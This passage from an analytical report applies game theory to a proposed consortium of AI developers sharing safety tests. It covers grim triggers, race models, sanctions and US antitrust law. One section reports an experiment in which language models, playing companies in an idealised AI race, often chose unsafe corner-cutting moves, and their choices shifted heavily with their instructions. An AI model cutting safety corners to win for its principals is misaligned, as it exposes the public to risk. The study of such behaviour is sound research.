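In the simulations, a player that punishes a defector will probably never meet it again, so other players benefit if the defector reforms. In a fixed group, the punishers themselves benefit. Suppose there are six developers, r is 3, and each punisher spends $40,000 to take $160,000 from a defector. Defecting saves $500,000, so four punishers are enough to make the defector contribute again. Each punisher then gets $500,000 a year from its contributions. Each would still prefer that another member spend the $40,000, but if only four are willing, any who drops out loses far more than that. Sanctions should therefore last at a lower r than they would among strangers.

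A small group also has a drawback, because each contribution helps a large share of the rivals a member wants to stay ahead of, as in the earlier population of eleven players.

Named members can also respond to what a particular firm did last year. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) covers a case between anonymity and a fixed group, in which players meet in new random groups but carry a simple record of their past conduct. Cooperation can survive if each contribution is worth sufficiently more when others contribute too. If it is worth less when others contribute, the only strict equilibrium is that nobody ever contributes. (In a strict equilibrium, any player who alone changes their behaviour does worse.) Safety tests may often be worth less when others contribute, like the virology studies mentioned earlier, so a public record of who contributed might not be enough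 if developers kept changing partners. Names also make retaliation easier.

Planning makes cooperation easier to start but sometimes harder to keep. Players who only copy high earners can't leave a state in which everyone defects, because there is no successful contributor to copy. Six companies that plan can sign an agreement on the same day, so they don't need a large share of contributors to appear by chance. But a firm that plans can also work out how long a defection would go unnoticed, and can stop contributing as soon as it expects the consortium to fail.

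### Stopping as the only sanction

Suppose six developers each contribute $1 million of testing a year and r is 3. If one defects, they all stop contributing for good rather than fine it, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. While everyone contributes, each firm nets $2 million a year. A firm that defects gets $2.5 million that year and nothing afterwards, so it gains $500,000 once and gives up $2 million in every later year.

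The result depends on w, the weight that a firm puts on the next period compared with this one. A firm with a w of 0.8 treats $1 next year as worth 80 cents today, either because it is impatient or because it doubts that the consortium will still exist. Contributing is worth (r − 1)/(1 − w) in total, while defecting is worth r(N − 1)/N once. Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

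w ≥ (N − r)/(r(N − 1))

For six firms with an r of 3, w must be at least 0.2. With an r of 1.5 it must be at least 0.6. The same condition can also be written as a threshold for r:

r ≥ N/(1 + w(N − 1))

This threshold has the same form as the earlier one for a consortium whose members withhold a share of the benefits from a defector, with w in place of that share. For six firms with a w of 0.8, r must be at least 1.2, which is also the threshold when the other five together impose a fine of $800,000. There is still a threshold, but it depends on the firms' patience. It approaches 1 as w does, so any r above 1 is enough if the firms are patient enough.

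The number of members has little effect on the w this formula requires. With an r of 1.5, six firms need a w of 0.6 and a hundred need 0.66. A small group has the advantage mainly because its members can see who has defected, and how quickly they see it matters a lot. If a defection takes k periods to notice, the firm benefits from defecting k times before the others stop cooperating, so w^k, rather than w, must reach the threshold. The table compares immediate detection with detection after four periods.

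| Synergy factor | Three members, noticed at once | Three members, noticed after four periods | Six members, noticed at once | Six members, noticed after four periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Cooperation depends on how much weight a firm puts on the time after the others catch it defecting. If the others take four quarters to notice a defection, a quarterly weight of 0.67 is the same as a yearly weight of 0.2. But judging a red team's effort could take several years, as the example of the sixteen tests showed. With an r of 1.8 and a yearly weight of 0.8, six firms could cooperate if detection took three years, but not four.

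Repetition can also sustain cooperation in some cases where the fine failed. In the earlier example where early tests were worth more than later ones, an $800,000 fine was too small to keep the sixth firm in. Under a grim trigger, that firm would contribute if its w were at least 0.26, because by not contributing it would risk losing its share of the whole $20 million a year.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when firms benefit unequally. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and would presumably gain something different from shared tests than Anthropic would. With an r of 3, six contributions of $1 million produce $18 million in benefits. A firm that receives 10% of them needs a w of 0.47 to keep contributing. A firm that receives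 5% gets back $900,000 for its $1 million, so no value of w would make contributing worthwhile. If each firm paid in proportion to what it received, the 5% firm would pay $300,000 and would need a w of only about 0.3. A consortium that asks for equal contributions could therefore lose its smallest beneficiaries first.

### When the threat fails

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Everyone defecting every year is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, as long as r is below N. So are many patterns of partial cooperation. With an r of 3, four firms could contribute while two never did, provided that the four would all stop if one of them dropped out. The arrangement would hold if the four had a w of at least one third. Each of the four would net $1 million a year and each free rider $2 million, so every firm would rather be one of the two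 free riders than one of the four contributors. The formula doesn't determine which of these patterns the six firms would settle into.

The punishment also hurts firms that have done nothing wrong. If one developer defects and everyone stops, the other five members lose $2 million a year each, and the public loses the tests. Those five would do better to carry on without the defector's contribution and still net $1.5 million each. But if the defector expects them to carry on and keep sharing with it, the threat to stop no longer deters it.

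A temporary suspension would do less damage than a permanent one. With an r of 3, a one-year suspension is enough to deter defection if w is at least 0.25. With an r of 1.5, a firm saves $750,000 by defecting and loses at most $500,000 from a one-year suspension, so the suspension would have to last two years, and w would have to be at least 0.82. Fines can lower the w required. At the same r of 1.5, a fine of $300,000 would reduce the w needed for a permanent suspension to deter defection from 0.6 to 0.47. A consortium with some prospect of lasting may therefore need much lighter fines than the one-round threshold would require.

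All of this fails if the members know when the consortium will end. If they commit to exactly three years, everyone defects in the third year because there is no future cooperation to lose. Since everyone will defect then anyway, nobody has a reason to contribute in the second year, or in the first. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) notes that if players don't believe threats that nobody would carry out, the only equilibrium of such a game is zero contribution in every round, whatever the return.

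People don't behave quite like this. *Super-Nash Performance* cites experiments in which people contribute at first, contribute less as the game goes on, and contribute again if they replay it. They also contribute more when the return is higher or when they can talk beforehand. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports significantly higher contributions when players knew the chance of meeting the same group again than when the game had a fixed end.

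Still, repetition alone can fail to sustain much cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner's groups stayed together throughout the experiment, yet those without punishment contributed little more than a quarter of the time at best. This may be partly because they could not talk to agree on a trigger. Experiments on group size don't settle the question either, because most use games with a fixed end, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out.

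AI developers are unlikely to agree on an end date for the consortium, but they may still expect it to end. A government might take over the testing, or one firm might expect to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others' results. With an r of 3, a firm that otherwise discounts the future by 10% a year would contribute even if it saw only a one-in-four chance of the consortium lasting another year. With an r of 1.5, it would need to see at least a two-in-three chance.

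### Recovering from a missed contribution

Under a grim trigger, a single mistake by one firm ends cooperation. For two players, a familiar alternative is tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. Murase and Baek (2018) explain why forgiving versions of tit-for-tat are hard to extend to larger groups. When one player misses a contribution, the others withhold theirs, and each of them then sees the rest withholding. They can't tell whether the others are correcting a mistake or attacking, so they keep withholding to protect themselves.

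Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, found a strategy that gets round this for a group of any size. Its rules, slightly simplified, are:

- contribute if everybody contributed last time;
- after defecting more than the others, or as often as the worst of them, contribute and accept their punishment;
- defect if another player has defected more often since everyone last contributed;
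- after a long breakdown, contribute again if all players but one did so last time;
- defect in every other case.

Suppose six developers follow these rules with an r of 3, and one of them misses its contribution by mistake. That year it nets $2.5 million and the others net $1.5 million each. The next year it contributes alone and loses $500,000, while each of the others gains $500,000. Each of the six has then netted $2 million over the two years, compared with $4 million if the mistake hadn't happened. In the third year they all contribute again.

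If everyone uses the strategy and mistakes are very rare, no player gains by switching to another, for any r between 1 and N. In the long run, no other player can earn more than one who uses it, which might appeal to companies that worry about falling behind a rival. A company could announce the strategy in advance, since rivals can't exploit that knowledge. Some simpler strategies are stable only when r is above a threshold. One of these is to contribute only if, in each of the last few rounds, either everyone or no one contributed.

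The strategy's drawback is that it requires a record of the last 2N − 1 rounds, which is five rounds for three firms and eleven for six. Murase and Baek had already proved that any strategy with these protections needs at least N rounds when there are three or more players. If the consortium checked contributions once a year, six firms would need eleven years of records, longer than most leading developers have existed in anything like their present form. With quarterly checks, they would need less than three years. The records would be simple to keep, because the rules depend mostly on the last round's actions and on how many times each member has defected.

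The larger difficulty is the rate of mistakes. With one mistake in every 10,000 decisions, Murase and Baek found that everyone cooperated 99.9% of the time in pairs, 99.7% in groups of three and 97.8% in groups of four. Real firms would miss contributions far more often than once in 10,000 decisions, and the guarantee also depends on players not discounting the future at all. Members can still borrow the basic idea of letting a firm that has missed a contribution make up for it and then return to normal.

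### Do ties between firms work like a network?

In some models, cooperation survives at a lower r because each player has fixed neighbours. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed players on a large grid, where each took part in five overlapping groups of five. Without punishment, contributors survived once r passed 3.74, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. With r at 3.8 and a punishment cost of 0.1, a fine of about 0.33 was enough to eliminate defection when the population started with equal numbers of defectors, contributors who did not punish, and contributors who did. In a well-mixed population of punishers and defectors with the same payoffs, about 80% would have to start as punishers for defection to die out.

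Players on the grid copy their neighbours, so clusters form. Punishers end up in different clusters from contributors who don't punish (second-order free riders). Defectors then take over the unprotected clusters, while the punishers survive and spread. This process depends on defectors. In their other 2010 paper, Helbing and colleagues found that once defectors had disappeared, punishers displaced the remaining second-order free riders extremely slowly, and that a small, steady inflow of new defectors sped this up.

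Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, found that below a certain fine, punishment did worse on a network than in a well-mixed population. They also derived the fine above which defection dies out on a network whatever the starting mixture. No fine achieves this in a well-mixed population. For the values just given, the network fine would have to be about 2.2 contributions, nearly seven times the one that worked on the grid. It is probably higher because their requirement is stricter and their players copy higher earners only slightly more often than chance.

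The ties between AI developers have little of the effect that ties between neighbours have in the models. They include Microsoft's stakes, the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon and Google, which also supply it with computing power. The grids had at least 160,000 players, which leaves room for clusters to form and spread. Six members of one consortium are all neighbours and share one pool, so punishers cannot separate from the members that exploit them. An investment instead changes how much one firm gains from another's success. A cloud supplier could put pressure on a customer with little loss to itself, but the customer would hesitate to punish its supplier.

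Tests between two companies come closest, because the pair can keep the results to itself. Other firms then gain nothing from the work. With an r of 1.5, the two would need a w of only one third to keep cooperating. But separate pairs would repeat much of the work that a consortium is meant to share.

### Two firms choosing how fast to go

Repetition may also help rivals to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as its lead over safety research grows. Before a disaster, each firm's profit rises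 with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

At a safe pace, both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research. Whether they can keep to that pace depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, b the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed.

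| Effective hazard | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing, but not a permanent safe pace |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | Either a safe pace or racing |
| Above (1 − g)a | A safe pace, but not a strategy of always racing |

In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both kept to the safe pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. If the leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing. Two firms can therefore go on racing when both would prefer the safe pace, because each expects the other to race. When the danger is low, even a good agreement can't hold, because each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. So firms that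 underestimate the risk will race even if they would have cooperated with better information.

A grim trigger, in which the firms threaten to race forever after anyone departs from the safe pace, works here too. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain a permanent safe pace if and only if it is worth at least as much to each of them as racing. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Shared testing that speeds up safety research could therefore make restraint easier even if the consortium never punished anyone.

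A safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can work in secret. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's models only after a delay, when the models go into use. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk jumps to a constant level as soon as the firms pass the safety limit, and the other values from the example stay the same, the longest delay at which a safe pace can survive is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.27 of the model's time units at 0.75, and about 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, a safe pace can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal work could shorten the delay. A consortium that tested its members' unreleased models would also shorten it, a benefit that the tests' synergy factor could easily leave out.

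Faster detection isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can permanently stop developing, with a risk of disaster only while the frontier is advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each learns of it only after a long delay, they may never stop, because neither can count on a timely response. If each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop, moderately fast detection can make matters worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. If the firms trust each other very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

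Both of these models have only two firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding more labs makes each lab race harder, at least if the industry's total risk at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. In that model, the White House accord doesn't slow the race, because it audits safety without reducing what each lab stands to gain from speed.

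## What changes when the members are racing each other?

In the public goods game, a defector gains a little each round and the others can respond in the next. In a race where most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, a developer that skips its safety work at the right moment might win before anyone can respond. The shared testing it loses could be worth little compared with the reward for winning.

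The game theorist The Anh Han has studied such races with several co-authors, using evolutionary models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set out the basic version. Two developers work through a series of rounds, and in each round they either do their safety work or skip it. Their earnings depend on:

- c, the cost of a round's safety work;
- s, the speed of a developer that skips it, compared with 1 for a developer that doesn't;
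- b, the market benefit in each round, which the two share in proportion to their speeds;
- B, the prize for finishing first, which they split if they tie;
- p, the chance that a developer that always skips safety work suffers a disaster and loses all its gains.

A developer that skips half of its safety work runs half the risk.

The usual values are c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000, in a race that takes a safe developer 100 rounds. From the market alone, two safe developers earn b/2 − c = 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn b/2 = 2 each. If only one skips its safety work, it earns sb/(s + 1) = 2.4, and its safe rival earns b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6. The prize is far larger, worth 100 a round when spread over the race, or 150 to a developer that finishes in two thirds of the time. The table gives a developer's average earnings per round, including the prize and the risk of disaster.

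| Disaster risk | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| 70% | 51 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

With a prize this large, the cost of safety and the market benefit hardly matter. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if half the prize is worth more than (1 − p)s times half the prize, which means that

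p > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues compare what each earns on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe developers come out ahead if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the two limits are risks of 33% and 78%. Developers face a dilemma between these limits because they would all earn more if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads. In simulations with 100 developers, unsafe development dominated at a risk of 60%, and safe development dominated at 90%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also earns developers more, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and advise against regulating it.

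That advice depends on the model counting only developers' earnings, which makes a 20% risk of disaster acceptable if taking it leaves them richer on average. If the disaster also hurt the public, the lower limit would have to fall, perhaps by a lot.

### What takes the place of r

In the race, the quantity 1/[s(1 − p)] plays a part similar to that of the synergy factor r, which the race lacks because it has no common pool. Developers as a group do better by being safe when this quantity exceeds 1, just as pooling benefits the group when r exceeds 1. A developer whose rivals are all safe does better by staying safe only when the quantity exceeds N, because a safe developer gets one Nth of the prize, while a lone unsafe one takes all of it. N is also the threshold for r without sanctions.

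For six developers with s at 1.5, the disaster risk would have to exceed 89% for a firm with five safe rivals to prefer staying safe, and it would have to be higher still for safety to spread through a mixed population. Han and colleagues give the upper limit of the dilemma as 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. This comes to 88% for three developers, 94% for five and 95% for six, while the lower limit stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from the safe developers.

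Shared testing could therefore be very valuable without changing this dilemma, because r appears in none of these conditions. It could even make the dilemma worse: if a firm that skips its own safety work can still read the others' findings, it may avoid some disasters, which lowers p for the firm the consortium most needs to deter.

Tit-for-tat doesn't help either. Han and colleagues included developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, but both limits stayed the same. By the time such a developer reacts, its rival is already ahead. In the earlier models of two firms choosing their pace, a firm that saw its rival speed up could still respond in time.

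All this applies to short races. In a long race, where the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more, safe developers and those that copy their rivals do well, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. Han and colleagues find that developers in long races sometimes take fewer risks than would be best for them. AI companies may disagree about which kind of race they are in. A firm that expects the next big advance to settle the contest has more reason to skip a test than one that expects to be selling models for decades.

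### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Sanctions in these models reduce a rival's speed. A safe developer might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate, and it slows itself down in doing so. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, first consider a sanction that slows both developers by the same amount, d. In a long enough race, their condition for punishers to do better than unsafe developers is roughly

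p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2d)

(The published formula multiplies two terms that its derivation divides.) With s at 1.5, a sanction that slows both developers by 0.5 lowers the upper limit of the dilemma from 78% to 71%. Slowing both by 1 lowers it to 60%. If the sanction slows both by 1.5, neither makes any progress and the dilemma disappears. A sanction can therefore work even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender, because a safe developer that is going to lose the race anyway gives up little by slowing down.

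By contrast, a sanction that slows its target much more than it slows the punisher can let the punisher win the race. Suppose it cuts an unsafe developer's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the punisher's by only 0.3, to 0.7. Punishers then spread even when the risk is low and developers would have earned more by taking it, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In their model, safe developers punish only unsafe ones, but a real firm could also win by using such a sanction on a careful rival.

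They also tried rewards, in which a safe developer speeds up other safe developers by giving up some of its own speed. Rewards never suppressed useful risk-taking. In the dilemma zone, though, rewards usually did no better than punishment, and often did worse. Few developers kept giving them, because those that accepted help without returning it did better. If pooled testing saves members time, it is a reward of this kind and has the same free-rider problem.

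### Penalties only for those who promise

A regulator would need to know p and s to punish only when the risk is high enough. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, points out that the data are usually missing early in a technology's development, and suggests voluntary agreements to get around this problem.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each of two developers can pledge beforehand to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a penalty. When the risk was low, unsafe developers that had made no pledge took over. At risks in the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers made the pledge, kept it and punished rivals that broke it. At higher risks, developers worked safely without pledging.

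Sanctions on everyone did worse. Sanctions that took little from the punisher and a lot from the target suppressed risk-taking across much of the low-risk zone, while inefficient sanctions left much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Pledges reduced both problems, whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers made the pledge and then ignored it.

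Pledges work partly because the punishers skip their own safety work when a rival refuses to pledge, so the rival gains no head start by refusing. This response is tolerable between two developers, but in a group of six, one refusal could lead all six to race. Han and colleagues leave pledges among more than two developers to later work. The larger group is the relevant case for the planned standards authority, whose first assessments may not cover Meta or many open-source developers.

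### Unequal developers

These models all assume well-mixed populations, usually of 100 developers that copy whoever earns more. But a company that loses the race for a decisive technology may not get another chance to apply what it learned.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, replaced the random meetings with networks of up to about 1,000 developers. Little changed on a grid, where every developer had the same number of rivals. On networks where a few developers had many rivals and most had few, unsafe development became much less common and the dilemma zone shrank. The best-connected developers also tended to be safer in short races. When the researchers made some of these well-connected developers always work safely, many of the others did too.

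The improvement came from inequality in earnings. A well-connected developer earns more in total because it runs many races at once, so others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the results were again close to those for a well-mixed population. Six consortium members that all compete with one another have equal numbers of rivals, so they don't get this benefit from the network. A company that competes in many markets, such as Google, might have some of a well-connected developer's influence, but that would depend on rivals copying it when they could overtake it instead.

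### People in an idealised race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5, with the same market earnings as in the model. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything. Only the winner faced this risk, which rose with its share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

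People were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. People's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The table compares people's choices from the second round on with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the experiment, at the main setting that Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse*. It also gives the points each player could expect if both always made the same choice.

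| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, people | Unsafe choices, model | Expected points, both always safe | Expected points, both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 98% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 2% | 59 | 7 |

People responded to the risk far less than the model's simulated players did. Fernández Domingos and Han could match people's averages only by making the simulated players experiment at random more often and give less weight to earnings when copying one another.

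Part of the explanation may be that people could mix safe and unsafe choices. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always plays safe. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Because a small lead is enough to take the whole prize, even a severe maximum risk does little to deter a single unsafe choice.

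The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing unsafely were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated odds rose with the player's lead. Both findings came from unplanned analyses, and neither establishes a cause.

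The experiment makes it plausible that one firm's corner-cutting would spread to its rivals, even if none of them likes taking risks. We can't use it to estimate how often firms would cut corners, because the players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or punish each other, and nobody outside the game could be hurt.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues repeated the race with seven language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people. Individual people varied widely, whereas most models behaved within a narrow range. In further tests on seven models, two of them not in the original group, changing the instructions from the most cautious character to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices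 by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, although the theory might suggest they would. However, there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

Pham and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven main models, so we don't know how well those followed the race. These results could matter if companies let AI agents make such decisions for them. They are very weak evidence of how a company's managers would choose, since a sentence of instructions can change a model's behaviour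 almost completely.

### A chance to win outright

The six developers in the earlier examples show how large a prize it takes to break up a consortium. With an r of 3, a grim trigger and a weight of 0.8 on the next year, a firm that keeps contributing can expect $10 million in total, which is $7.5 million more than the $2.5 million a firm gets by defecting.

Suppose the first firm to reach some advance wins a market worth $1 billion, and a member could get there sooner by skipping an agreed test. The member gains by defecting if skipping the test raises its chance of winning by more than 0.75 percentage points, after allowing for any added risk of disaster. Even if r were 6, the increase would only have to exceed 2 points, or 0.2 points if the prize were $10 billion. Adding the usual fine of $800,000 would hardly change these figures.

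So a high return on shared testing can't hold a consortium together once a member believes that defecting would noticeably improve its chance of winning a very large prize. The race models probably exaggerate how often this would happen, because they assume that whoever finishes first wins the whole prize, however small the lead. In a real market, a two-week lead may be worth almost nothing.

Shared testing would help more if it made careful members faster than firms that run no tests, but pooling can only reduce the time that tests take. A defector would fall behind only if membership also provided something that speeds up development, such as computing power, and the other members could take it away.

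The temptation to skip tests is also likely to come late in the race. While winning is still far off, skipping one test does little for a firm's chances, and the shared results are worth having. Years of reliable contributions would therefore be weak evidence that a member will still run the agreed test when it thinks the next model could win.

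## Which sanctions could developers use, and have pacts without them held?

A member that thinks its next AI model could win the race will weigh that prize against the sanctions the other members can impose. In the theoretical models, that sanction is a fine. Real developers have at least five sanctions to choose from, and the table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Sanction | Loss to the defector (β) | Cost to those who impose it (γ) | Would they go through with it? |
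|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Unpredictable, and often small | Low, unless the defector retaliates | Probably, since one member can act alone |
| Loss of certification | Large if customers, insurers or governments insist on the certificate, otherwise small | Low for members, because the certifier does the work | Less likely if the defector pays the certifier |
| Loss of shared findings | Up to the full value of the others' testing | Low, unless it makes an accident more likely | Likely for routine results, unlikely for urgent warnings |
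| Contractual penalty | Whatever the contract sets, within legal limits | Legal fees and managers' time | Likely if a third party already holds the money |
| Expulsion | All future benefits of membership | The expelled firm's future contributions, and a possible lawsuit | Unlikely in a group of six |

Even a little bad publicity should be enough to deter a defector, but it may not cost the firm anything. In the six-member example with an r of 1.8, a defector saves $700,000. For a firm with $10 billion in revenue, bad publicity outweighs that saving if the lost profits exceed 0.007% of revenue. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but Google doesn't seem to have lost many customers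 over it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in July. Two months later, it signed a White House safety accord alongside firms with much better grades.

Certification has the same weakness until someone requires the certificate. If a large insurer refused to cover uncertified models, losing its certificate could cost a firm far more than it had saved by defecting.

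A contract could name a sum that a member owes if it doesn't deliver. American courts usually enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the others' loss, and refuse if it is so high that it amounts to a punishment. When a member withholds one unit, the others lose r(N − 1)/N between them, while the defector saves 1 − r/N. The loss exceeds the saving whenever r is above 1, as it must be for the pool to be worth having. So a contract that only compensates the other members is enough to deter defection, provided they can prove the breach.

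At an r of 1.8, the others lose $1.5 million and the defector saves $700,000, so the others would need to win about 47% of the time to deter defection. They could probably do that when a member failed to deliver computing hours, but not when its red team didn't try very hard. Members could make the threat more credible by each leaving a deposit with an arbitrator, so that a defector would have to argue to get its money back.

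Expulsion costs a defector the most. If a firm values each year's money at 0.8 times the previous year's, a net loss of $800,000 a year starting next year is equivalent to losing $3.2 million today. But if the firm would otherwise have gone back to contributing, each of the five remaining members also loses $300,000 a year, equivalent to $1.2 million today. They lose nothing if the firm would never have contributed again, but they have to decide whether to expel it before they know which it would have done.

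### Why rivals can't freely punish a rival

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A member that decides alone to stop working with a defector usually faces little legal risk, but if five members agree to do it together, the statute can apply to their agreement. A firm that proves an illegal boycott can recover three times its losses.

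The Supreme Court has ruled on private industry policing several times. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild investigated offenders, held hearings and fined members, much as a consortium might, and the Court ruled the whole arrangement illegal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused its seal of approval to a gas burner, and gas companies then allegedly refused to supply fuel for it. The Court let the burner's maker sue.

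The Court was later more lenient toward such groups in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. It ruled that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something firms need in order to compete.

A consortium of the leading developers might well meet that description. Losing its certificate would do little harm and raise few legal questions if the certificate were only a courtesy, but would be a severe penalty, and much more likely to end up in court, if no bank or government would buy an uncertified model. So the legal risk tends to rise with β, which theorists usually treat as a number the group can choose. The safest approach is probably to write down in advance what each member owes, give an accused firm a hearing, and withhold only benefits that the pool itself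 provides.

### Shared testing and agreed slowdowns

Joint testing is legally much safer than joint punishment. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

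But it excludes agreements that restrict output. A pause agreed among leading developers would look like one, because they would all be offering customers less than they could. Courts have been unsympathetic to rivals who defend such restraints on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider this defence.

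The promise to test every model before release, listed earlier as a contribution, is a safety procedure, but if no member may release until the others have finished testing, it also controls when products reach the market. A consortium would be safer legally if it set a fixed, short testing period and let each developer decide whether to release, but it would also be less able to stop a dangerous release.

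The difference between testing and pausing began to matter in practice in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

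The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove that there was an agreement. They cite public praise for a rival's essay, which is not obviously a deal, and a July statement on slowing automated AI development, signed by senior employees of several labs. The suit is about the pace of AI development and does not seem to threaten the sharing of a virology test. But even a weak suit leads to legal bills and requests for internal emails, and a company's lawyers may respond by discouraging all contact with rivals.

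### The request for an exemption

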